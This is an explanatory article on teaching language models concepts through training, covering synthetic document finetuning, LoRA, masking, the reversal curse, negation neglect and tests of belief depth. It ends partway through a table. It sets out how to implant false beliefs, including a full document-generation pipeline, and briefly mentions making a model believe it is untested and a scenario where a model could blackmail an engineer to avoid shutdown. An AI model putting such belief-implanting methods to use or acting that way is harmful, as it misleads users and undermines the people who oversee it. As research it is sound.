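# Teaching concepts to language models by training: cost, durability and entanglement of what is learned

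## Ways to teach a language model a concept

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. During training, it acquires facts, categories and habits of judgement that nobody entered individually. Teaching it a concept means adding to these deliberately. A developer chooses a claim, a group of linked claims, a category or a value, then changes the model, or the text it reads, until it uses the concept correctly.

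Companies can use added training to teach a model about events after its original training text ends, and about how they want it to behave. Safety researchers may also need a model to believe something false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, want to test a model that believes it is not being tested. This is one reason much of the research uses false claims. Another is that false claims make it easier to tell what the added training taught. If a model repeats a claim that almost no ordinary text contains, it very probably learned the claim from that training.

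In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. This claim is a convenient example because it is small, conflicts with a great many recipes, and has consequences that researchers can test without asking about oven temperature. Researchers in this area say that a model "believes" such a claim when it behaves as if the claim were true. They don't use the word to imply anything about what goes on inside the model.

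### Next-token prediction and masking

A model reads text as tokens, which are short strings: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, billions of them in current models, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The standard measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

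Loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, θ is the model's weights, and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

Suppose that after the words "Bake the cake at" a model gives 350 a probability of 0.90 and 450 a probability of 0.01 (invented figures, with each number counted as one token). If the training document continues with 450, that token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. It would add only about 0.1 if its probability were 0.90. The optimiser adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. After enough such documents, 450 becomes the likely continuation and 350 becomes less likely, since the probabilities add up to one.

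The optimiser makes whatever change to the weights lowers the loss on these documents, and nothing in the formula refers to cakes or to whether the documents are true. The same weights also produce the model's predictions about bread, ovens and everything else. Most of the difficulties of teaching by training come from these two facts.

Not every token has to count towards the loss. A developer can mask part of a text, which means leaving its tokens out of the sum while the model still reads them as context:

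Loss = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The mask mₜ is 1 for a token that counts toward the loss and 0 for a masked one, and M is the number of tokens that count. When the training examples are questions with answers, the usual practice is to mask the questions. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of objective, summing the log-probability of each answer token given the whole prompt and the answer tokens before it. This trains the model to answer a question it is given, but not to write the question.

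Whether the loss includes the user's turns affects what a model retains from training on conversations. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations that reinforced a false fact and trained a model on them. Including both sides of the conversation in the loss worked about as well as training on documents, but when they masked the user's turns, the model's answers agreed with the false fact less often.

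Masking can also tie a concept to a cue. In their main recipe, Slocum and colleagues put a marker string before every synthetic document and masked the marker, so that the model learned the content given the marker without learning to write the marker. This, along with mixing in some ordinary web text, made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger extended the idea to thousands of facts, placing a statement of the relevant fact in a masked block before each training document. They wanted the model to learn a general rule of treating whatever is in the block as true, including facts absent from its training.

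### What a concept can be, and how to test for it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. For teaching purposes, the definition also needs a test of correct use, because a model may reproduce a sentence from its training and be unable to do anything else with it.

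The cake claim is a single fact, and the natural way to test whether a model has learned it is to set a task that depends on the fact without asking the model to state it. Slocum and colleagues asked their models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety protocols in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. A hotter oven should wear out sooner, so learning the claim should change the maintenance estimate too.

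Most facts are linked to other facts. Another claim from the same experiments is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, which doesn't specify whether the length of the Earth's year changes. The researchers therefore wrote a "universe context" for each claim, a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim holds, with background, reasons and consequences. A test of linked facts has to ask about several of them and check that the answers are consistent.

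Suppose a developer teaches a model a new category by training it on fifty labelled cakes. In this made-up example, a cake is "hot-set" if its crust firms before the middle has finished rising. To use the category correctly, the model must sort cakes that were not in its training data, including some that look hot-set but don't meet the definition. Reciting the definition would be much weaker evidence that it had learned the concept.

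Values are harder to test, because a model can do the right thing for another reason. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about dispatchers who decide which ship to send on a trading run. The dispatchers follow a charter of seven rules in one set of documents and maximise profit in another. The test uses runs on which the charter and profit favour different ships, so that the model's motive can be inferred from its choice. Conversation was a poor substitute for this test. Two of the models discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates, but one followed it in most of its choices while the other mostly chose the more profitable ship.

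Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) likewise worried that a model might memorise this document but not act on it. They tested the model's recall of the document and its answers to open questions about values, and separately tested its conduct in fictional scenarios, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

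### Activations, features and probes

A model's behaviour and its internal state are both evidence of what it has learned. As a model processes text, it computes a vector at each layer for each token, often containing several thousand numbers. These vectors are called activations. They depend on the text the model is processing, while its weights stay the same from one text to the next. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones.

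A feature is a property that the model represents, and researchers commonly picture it as a direction in activation space. If φ is the direction for some property and h is the activation vector, then φ·h measures how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the output towards that property. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour. They regard single directions as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts, and they list counterexamples. Models also seem to have more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

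A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a model's activations to test whether they carry a given property. It is usually a logistic regression, which learns a vector w and a number b and computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe for truth at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied it to the facts they had implanted. For the cake claim, success means that the probe labels the 450°F statement true and the 350°F statement false. A probe detects information that can be read from the activations, but a researcher has to intervene on that information to learn whether the model relies on it.

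### The routes

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and varied corpus. Post-training, mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, turns the resulting model into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between the two, typically intermediate in size and using more specialised data than pretraining, mixed with some general text. Developers can teach a concept at any of these stages or after all of them. The list below runs roughly from the methods that change the model least to those that change it most.

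1. Text in the prompt. The developer writes the claim into the model's input, where it serves as context for every token that follows. The weights do not change, and the effect goes when the text goes. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one.

2. Activation steering. Software adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. The weights again stay as they were, and one number sets the strength.

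3. Direct editing of weights. An algorithm finds where the weights link a subject to a fact and overwrites the link without any training. AlphaEdit, one such method, treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values: the activation at the last token of the subject is the key, and the edit attaches a new value to it, 450°F in place of 350°F. Anything longer has to go in as a series of one-sentence replacements.

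4. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions and answers. The optimiser continues training an existing model on prompts with the desired answers, usually with the loss on the answers alone. The claim enters the weights as something the assistant tends to output.

5. SFT on documents. The optimiser trains the model on articles, textbook passages and the like that take the claim for granted, with nearly every token in the loss. When a language model has written the documents, the method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for one claim, plus 40,000 ordinary web documents.

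6. Documents in midtraining or pretraining. The same kind of text joins the training corpus before the model becomes an assistant, and the later stages build on the result. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the midtraining mix held 39,989 synthetic documents on animal welfare, 13.63 million tokens in all, and about as much web text. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

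The ordering is loose. A light fine-tune may alter a model less than a clumsy edit does, and SFT on answers and SFT on documents can differ only in their data. That difference does seem to matter. Kutasov and colleagues converted sets of documents about the constitution into chats and trained separate models on each format. The models trained on documents did better on factual recall, and the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that chat data may teach the model that the assistant makes things up on the topic, while documents would teach it that the information is true, but they say they do not fully understand the result. Masking the user's turns affected the results for the cake-style facts, so some of the gap here may come from masking rather than format.

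A method's name doesn't reliably show which route was used either. Kutasov and colleagues call their method SDF, but they apply it to a base model before chat training, which makes it midtraining by the definition above. The concept therefore has to persist through all the training that follows. Slocum and colleagues apply SDF to a finished assistant.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets the optimiser change every weight. Much of the work on implanted beliefs uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two small matrices whose product serves as the change:

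W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Together, B and A have r(d + k) trainable numbers, compared with dk in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has 1,000,000 weights, a rank-1 update has 2,000 trainable numbers, or 0.2% as many, and a rank-64 update has 128,000.

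The rank also limits what the change can do. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so for an input x the update adds B multiplied by the number Ax. The output can change only along the direction B, in proportion to the input's component along the direction A. Rank r allows r such pairs of directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model, and subtracting BA afterwards recovers the original weights exactly.

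Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, to particular tasks, even though the full rank of its matrices was as high as 12,288. Implanting a belief seems to require a higher rank or more training. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, a single pass over the 40,000 documents produced a much weaker belief, but ten passes restored its strength. Even a rank-1 update can affect text unrelated to the belief, because it acts on every input that has some component along its input direction.

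### Cost, depth, durability and entanglement

Four questions apply to all these routes. The first is how many documents and how much computation the teaching requires, and how much it damages the model's other abilities. The second is how deeply the model learns the concept, meaning whether it uses 450°F in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it the way it represents true statements. The third is durability, or how much of the concept remains after further training on other data. The fourth is entanglement with other concepts, or how much a change to the cake claim also changes what the model outputs about bread or the reliability of cookbooks.

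Control and durability seem to conflict. A prompt is easy to reword, restrict to some conversations or delete, but the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues produced by prompting tended to collapse under pressure, while those they produced by training on documents often held. Training, however, puts the claim into weights that serve many other purposes, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a line of text. It is an open question whether a developer can produce deep, lasting beliefs and keep the control that a prompt gives. The answer for one claim, 40,000 documents and a mid-sized model may not hold for a billion tokens and a much larger model.

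## How fine-tuning turns text into usable knowledge

Training a model on text about a concept first changes which words it predicts in that text. To be useful, the change has to carry over to questions worded differently, and then to problems where the concept is one step in the reasoning. In several of the best-known results on fine-tuning, models learned to predict the training text but failed on reworded questions and on problems that required reasoning with the concept.

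### From trained sentences to inference

A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score and computes the probabilities from the scores. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores is

∂ℓ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where zⱼ is the score of candidate j, pⱼ is its probability, and yⱼ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others. The optimiser moves against this gradient. In the invented cake figures used earlier, 450 had a probability of 0.01 and 350 had 0.90, so the first update pushes the score of 450 up with a strength of 0.99 and the score of 350 down with a strength of 0.90. Once 450 has reached 0.90, the upward push has shrunk to 0.10. A model therefore learns almost nothing from a token it can already predict.

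The optimiser can change the scores only by changing weights, which the model also uses for other predictions. If the model processes "What should I set the oven to for a sponge?" much as it processes the training sentence, the update also raises the score for 450 as an answer to that question. If the two computations have little in common, the answer hardly changes, and the loss doesn't require it to.

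In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues tracked this process by inserting passages about invented subjects into the training data of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate checkpoints are public. They measured the probability of the right answer on three kinds of test: the passage's own wording, a paraphrase, and a conclusion that combines several of its facts. Each exposure raised the probability a little on all three, least on the combined facts, and part of each gain faded as training moved on to other text. This suggests that the later steps happen gradually alongside the first, but more weakly. A fact seems to appear suddenly because the model outputs the right answer only once it is more probable than the alternatives.

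In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues found a much more abrupt pattern in models trained from scratch on synthetic biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common, then plateaued, unable to attach particular facts to particular people. During the plateau, they formed the attention circuits that carry information from a name to the place where the model needs the attribute. They learned individual facts once those circuits were in place.

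The two results are probably compatible. OLMo could already look up facts about a named subject when Chang and colleagues inserted new ones, while the models in the biography experiments first had to learn how. Fine-tuning a finished assistant resembles the OLMo case, so gradual growth is the better default assumption. The experiments on implanted beliefs are too coarse to check this. Slocum and colleagues trained at only four corpus sizes and saw belief in a false claim emerge somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

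The effect of training also depends on how close the question is to the training text. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then asked them direct political questions and broader questions about worldview. The ideological shift was smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but it still affected a downstream task measuring gender bias. Changing the language of the question seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts using only English documents, and the models agreed with those facts just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

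A model can learn to use a claim in inference before it favors that claim in a direct comparison. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model then used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse-square law.

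### Why memorised text can be out of reach

A model may reproduce a training sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the clearest demonstration in a 2023 paper on knowledge storage and extraction, part of their *Physics of Language Models* series. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, with attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. The test therefore measured whether the model could apply the question-answering skill it learned on the first half to people it had seen only in biographies.

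When trained on one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost word for word but answered fewer than about a tenth of the test questions correctly. When each person had several biographies that varied in wording and sentence order, it answered well over nine-tenths correctly. Fine-tuning on more questions did not make up for the lack of variety.

After training on varied biographies, a probe could read a person's attributes from the model's activations at the person's name. After training on a single version of each biography, the attributes became readable only once the model had processed much of the text before them. If every copy of a biography gives the birthplace, then the university, then the employer, the model can learn to predict the employer from that sequence without linking it to the name. A question about where the person works supplies the name but not the sequence.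 Varying the text makes the sequence unreliable, which leaves the name as the only reliable cue. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting the biographies of only some people improved extraction for the others, so the model was learning a general way of storing facts as well as the facts themselves.

Fine-tuned models can also fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, also from 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some statements put the name before the description, and others put it after. When the largest GPT-3 model had read the description first, it could produce the right name from the description about 97% of the time, but it could almost never produce the right description from the name. When it had read the name first and was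 then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The same asymmetry appeared in facts that researchers had not added to the training data. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Web text mentions Tom Cruise's mother mostly on pages about Tom Cruise. Paraphrasing alone doesn't help, because every paraphrase in these experiments kept the original order. The failure concerns only facts stored in a model's weights. When the prompt contained "A is B", these models readily inferred that B is A.

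Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that the transformer's design does not rule out reversal, although for a while it had seemed that it might. They wrote each fact as a triple (e₁, r, e₂), such as (Tom Smith, wife, Mary Stone), with a reverse (e₂, r⁻¹, e₁). They trained small transformers on both directions for one set of entities and on a single, randomly chosen direction for another, then tested the missing direction. The important change was to represent each person and each relation in the input by its own learned vector, so the model never had to assemble "Mary Stone" from the tokens of her name.

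Under these conditions, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the correct answer, so 1.0 means the correct answer always ranked first. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 and mostly rose with the number of entities in the training set. They are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun chose the best checkpoint by its performance on the test examples, but a model that could not reverse facts would score close to zero.

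Wang and Sun therefore look for the cause in how a model gets from names to concepts, and they suggest two possible causes, one of which is inconsistency. A model represents "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and nothing in training forces the two representations to match. The model may in effect hold one fact about a person when it reads the name and another when it writes it.

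The second proposed cause is interference between concepts during learning. Suppose that a layer builds the representations of two people, a and b, from a shared set of columns vᵢ, so that a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ, where α and β are the strengths with which each name activates the layer's neurons. The gradient for each shared column mixes the two people: it is αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b. After one step of size η, with the activations held fixed, the representation of the first person has moved by

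Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the update from a's own training text. The second is the part of b's update that also changes a, in proportion to the overlap αᵀβ. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and αᵀβ is 1, so b's gradient has half the weight of a's own in a's update. People with similar names will tend to overlap more, even if they have nothing else in common.

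To test this, Wang and Sun gave their entities two-token names and varied how many entities shared each first or last token. The model they used predicts the representation of the answer instead of its tokens. It can learn reversal from names, but its performance fell steadily as more entities shared tokens. Adding memory layers that keep concepts more separate improved performance. The design is not yet close to a usable language model, because someone must specify in advance where in the network the concept representations sit.

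Most earlier remedies changed the data or the training objective, for example by reversing or permuting segments of sentences. Wang and Sun regard these as sidestepping the problem, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to understand transformers. But a developer with one concept to teach can simply sidestep it, by mentioning the cake before 450°F in half of the documents and the temperature first in the rest.

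### Unknown facts and hallucination

Learning new facts can also impair a model's use of facts it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in their 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (a hallucination is a fluent but false answer). They first sorted factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, sampling repeatedly under different prompts. They counted a question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers of equal size, varying only the share of unknown questions.

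The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had fitted. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data had a similar effect. The most useful training examples were those the model could sometimes answer, and training on only the best-known facts left it worse at the uncertain ones.

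Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them to use what they have. A plausible explanation for the harm is that training a model to answer confidently about facts it doesn't know also teaches it to answer confidently without a basis, and gradient updates can't confine this habit to the new facts. The biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues suggest a second mechanism. Their models began to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same time as they gained knowledge about familiar ones, and fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the facts the models had already stored.

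Fine-tuning can teach facts despite this result. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a question and a short answer for each fact, a format that Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest would teach little. The methods that do implant facts use thousands of texts for a single claim.

### The document pipeline

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues described the standard method for producing those texts, building on earlier Anthropic work that used synthetic documents to give models beliefs about their own training. A language model does nearly all of the writing. The steps below use their cake example, in which the false advice also includes frozen butter, but the details of the documents are invented.

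1. Universe context. The researcher writes the background description introduced earlier. For the cake, it would explain why bakers settled on 450°F and what the heat does to the batter.

2. Key facts. From the description, the pipeline extracts a set of short statements that summarise the belief, such as the oven temperature and the state of the butter. Each goes through the remaining steps separately, so none depends on a passing mention.

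3. Document types. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms the kinds of text in which the fact might naturally occur online: a recipe blog, a catering-college handout, an oven manual.

4. Document ideas. The model expands each type into specific plans. The oven manual might become a troubleshooting page for cakes that come out pale.

5. Full documents. The model writes several documents for each idea.

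6. Revision. The model criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

In the main experiments, this process produced about 40,000 documents per belief. The branching at steps 3 to 5 makes the documents varied, whereas asking a model 40,000 times for "an article about baking cakes at 450°F" would produce many similar articles.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision substantially increased belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted that context, and the revision step had been removing the contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision gave a more modest benefit. Slocum and colleagues, who used almost the same pipeline, also found that one round of revision helped, while a second left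 belief unchanged or slightly lower.

Wang and colleagues found that machine-written documents taught the model facts about true events after its training data ended roughly as well as real pretraining documents did, and sometimes better. This may be because ordinary news articles are not written to reinforce one fact.

### What matters in the documents

The bug had tested consistency by accident, and Slocum and colleagues then tested it deliberately. They began with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Claude then revised the documents to improve one of these qualities at a time. Revising for consistency with the universe context raised belief substantially, as did revising for more direct support of the claim. Revising for realism had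 much less effect.

The apparent authority of the sources had little effect either, although earlier research suggested that models learn to give more weight to text that looks reliable. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, then with believable invented ones, then removed them altogether, and belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, most of all on one that shows the model technical descriptions of both versions of the fact. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with authority.

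Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document diversity by keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents and varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the low end, the corpus consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as any on direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on tests that required applying it elsewhere, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

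This fits and extends Allen-Zhu and Li's finding. Rewording a fact was enough for the model to answer questions about it, and placing the fact in many settings let the model use it. Paraphrases change the words around 450°F but always lead to the same conclusion, so training can reduce the loss by strengthening one association. An oven manual, a safety regulation and a review of a baking show each use the temperature for a different purpose. To predict all of them, the model has to make the fact available to many kinds of computation. The variety of formats may also partly explain why documents did better than plain expository text with the same total number of tokens.

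Chats work about as well as documents only when the loss includes the user's side. This is a little surprising, because the assistant delivers most of the false information in these chats. Perhaps a user who takes 450°F for granted in a question teaches the model that other people in this world believe it too, which an assistant's assertion doesn't do. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result is useful in practice, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only chats for GPT-4.1, and the method still implanted strong beliefs there.

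#### The claim itself

Some claims are hard to teach a model with any corpus. Wang and colleagues compared invented events after the model's knowledge cutoff, false versions of events before it, and egregious falsehoods such as cubic gravity. On their most demanding test, belief was strongest for the invented events, weaker for the false versions of real events, and weakest for the egregious falsehoods.

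Slocum and colleagues tried to predict this before training. For each of 24 false facts, they took two measurements from the untrained model. One was the model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, which was a weak predictor. The other was the normalised log-probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions that also offered the true one. They fitted a one-parameter S-shaped curve from this second measurement to belief after training. On most of their tests, r² was near 0.6, so the model's prior accounted for roughly three-fifths of the variation between facts. A developer can make this measurement in minutes, before generating any documents.

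The correlation probably overstates how much the prior affects training. For some of the invented recent events, the untrained model already preferred the false version, because the researchers had chosen true events that were surprising. Those false facts score high before and after training, whatever the documents contribute. The model can also learn implausible sentences. An implausible token produces a larger gradient than a plausible one, so the optimiser adjusts the model more for "inverse cube" than for a believable detail about a golfer's career. The more likely obstacle is what the model has already learned about orbits, tides and worked gravity problems, which all supports the inverse-square law and which the new documents only partly address.

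### Claims marked as false

The loss contains no term for truth, but a document can open with a warning that its contents are false. Slocum and colleagues tested two such warnings. The short one said that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. The warnings reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The same was true when the researchers put the warnings in chats.

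The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and answered that the contents were false. The original Llama model also rated most of the synthetic documents without a disclaimer as highly likely to be machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Teaching a model about the technique made no difference either. One model was trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning and then on false documents, and it came to believe them as readily as the others did.

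In 2026 Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested much heavier warnings and named the effect negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents presenting each claim as true, then surrounded the text with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. For each claim they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, and asked it 50 questions.

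| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings reduced belief by less than 4 percentage points. Repeating them immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little further difference. The researchers found the effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and with other kinds of label. When documents described a claim as fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief still rose from 12% to more than 97%.

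Putting the negation inside the sentence worked. After training on documents that treated each claim as a myth, using sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one of two claims and 7% for the other. The second claim was that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in open answers but tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence, because every document had put his name close to the word. When the researchers masked the words related to dentistry, belief dropped to 1.6%.

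The form of the loss helps explain why a model can learn a claim from a document that warns the claim is false. Even with a warning at the top, the model still has to predict "won the 100 metres" further down, and each of those tokens pushes the weights towards the claim. The model learns to predict the warning as a separate stretch of text, whereas in "did not win" it learns to produce the negation as part of the same sequence.

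A model could in principle learn the documents perfectly without believing the claim, by predicting it only where a warning precedes it. Mayne and colleagues tested whether such a solution exists by training a model on the heavily negated documents together with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. The model learned to predict the documents and still denied the eruption, and its loss on unseen documents was 1.12, the same as without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. So the documents fit either belief equally well, but ordinary training leads the model to treat the claim as true, for reasons that are still unexplained.

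It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond fine-tuning. Pretraining corpora contain huge amounts of fiction, yet pretrained models don't generally treat Hogwarts as a real school in Scotland. One difference may be that the corpora also include many pages that discuss the novels as fiction, in sentences that themselves contain the correction. A set of fine-tuning documents about a single claim lacks this context.

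Negation neglect can affect behaviour as well as belief. Mayne and colleagues labelled conversations in which an assistant behaves harmfully as examples of what a model should not do. Training on them made one Qwen model misbehave about as often as training on the same conversations without the label, although this did not happen with every model. A developer who writes documents about values therefore has reason to describe good conduct and use few examples of bad conduct.

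#### Pretending

One kind of label did stop a model from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, gave the false universe context, described it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model did not believe the claims, even plausible ones. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly worked. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed whatever the model uses for role-play but not what it uses to answer honestly.

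A simpler possibility is that the model can read the answer off the prompt, which already contains the claim, so 450 has a high probability before any training. The term pⱼ − yⱼ is then close to zero, and the weights change little. Mayne and colleagues report a short experiment supporting this explanation, which they left out of their paper. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked it, and trained the model to reply with a full document about the claim. The model didn't take up the belief at all, although nobody had asked it to pretend. The longer disclaimers used by Slocum and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they also summarised the claim in advance but had little effect on whether the model believed plausible facts. It would help to know whether those summaries counted towards the loss.

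Sutradhar and Roger use the same arrangement in their masked blocks of facts. The model's belief depends on what the block contains, so a developer can change it by editing the prompt. One training run works for any number of facts, whereas the usual method needs a separate run for each. The resulting beliefs come close to those from separate runs on some tests and fall short on others, but they were still getting stronger as the number of training facts increased.

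Teaching a model to assert something while leaving its earlier belief in place may have costs of its own. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares training text that instructs the model to assert a false fact, and never to admit that it is false, with text that simply describes a world where the fact is true. The researchers used a probe to score true and false statements inside the model and computed

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

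where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large margin after training means that the model still represents the original fact as the true one. Across their models, a larger surviving margin went with more misaligned behaviour, and the least misaligned models were those in which the false fact had fully replaced the true one. The result is a correlation, and the implausibility of a claim could be behind both. If it holds up, though, a half-learned falsehood is worse than a fully learned one, and the immersive documents of the standard pipeline are safer than explicit instructions to say what is false.

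## How to tell whether a taught concept has gone deep

If a half-learned falsehood is worse than a fully learned one, developers need a way to tell them apart, and asking the model directly isn't enough.

Slocum and colleagues propose a measure called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like the facts a model learned in ordinary pretraining. It has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it, even when the connection takes several steps. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when it examines its own answers or when someone argues against it. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements. The idea comes partly from philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who treat attributing a belief to something as a way of predicting what it will do.

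### Testing the cake claim

The smart-oven coding task, the bakery safety advice and the estimate of maintenance costs all test generality. The coding task gives the model tools and realistic requirements, and tests whether 450°F appears in the code it writes.

The most indirect test is the maintenance estimate, a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses). Suppose a bakery has four ovens costing $10,000 each (all figures here are invented). If an oven lasts ten years at 350°F, replacing them costs $4,000 a year. If running at 450°F cuts the life to eight years, the cost rises to $5,000. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other guesses, so the final number reveals little about which temperature was assumed.

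Slocum and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judge the reasoning as well as the answer. For Fermi estimates, they told it to count a high budget as belief only if the answer also contained a detail specific to the false version, such as the temperature itself. This excludes lucky guesses, but a model that brings up its training topic too readily may score better than one that draws the right inference without stating such a detail.

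To test robustness, the researchers had Claude argue with the trained model over four turns, pointing out contradictions the claim creates. They also told the trained model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, they showed it a passage that assumed the claim and asked what was wrong with the passage.

The cake claim is a hard case for these tests. Besides the hot oven and frozen butter, the full version includes a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water added to the batter. Slocum and colleagues class it among their least plausible claims.

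### Twenty-four claims and three methods

The main experiment used 24 false claims in four classes.

| Class | Claims | What they contradict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
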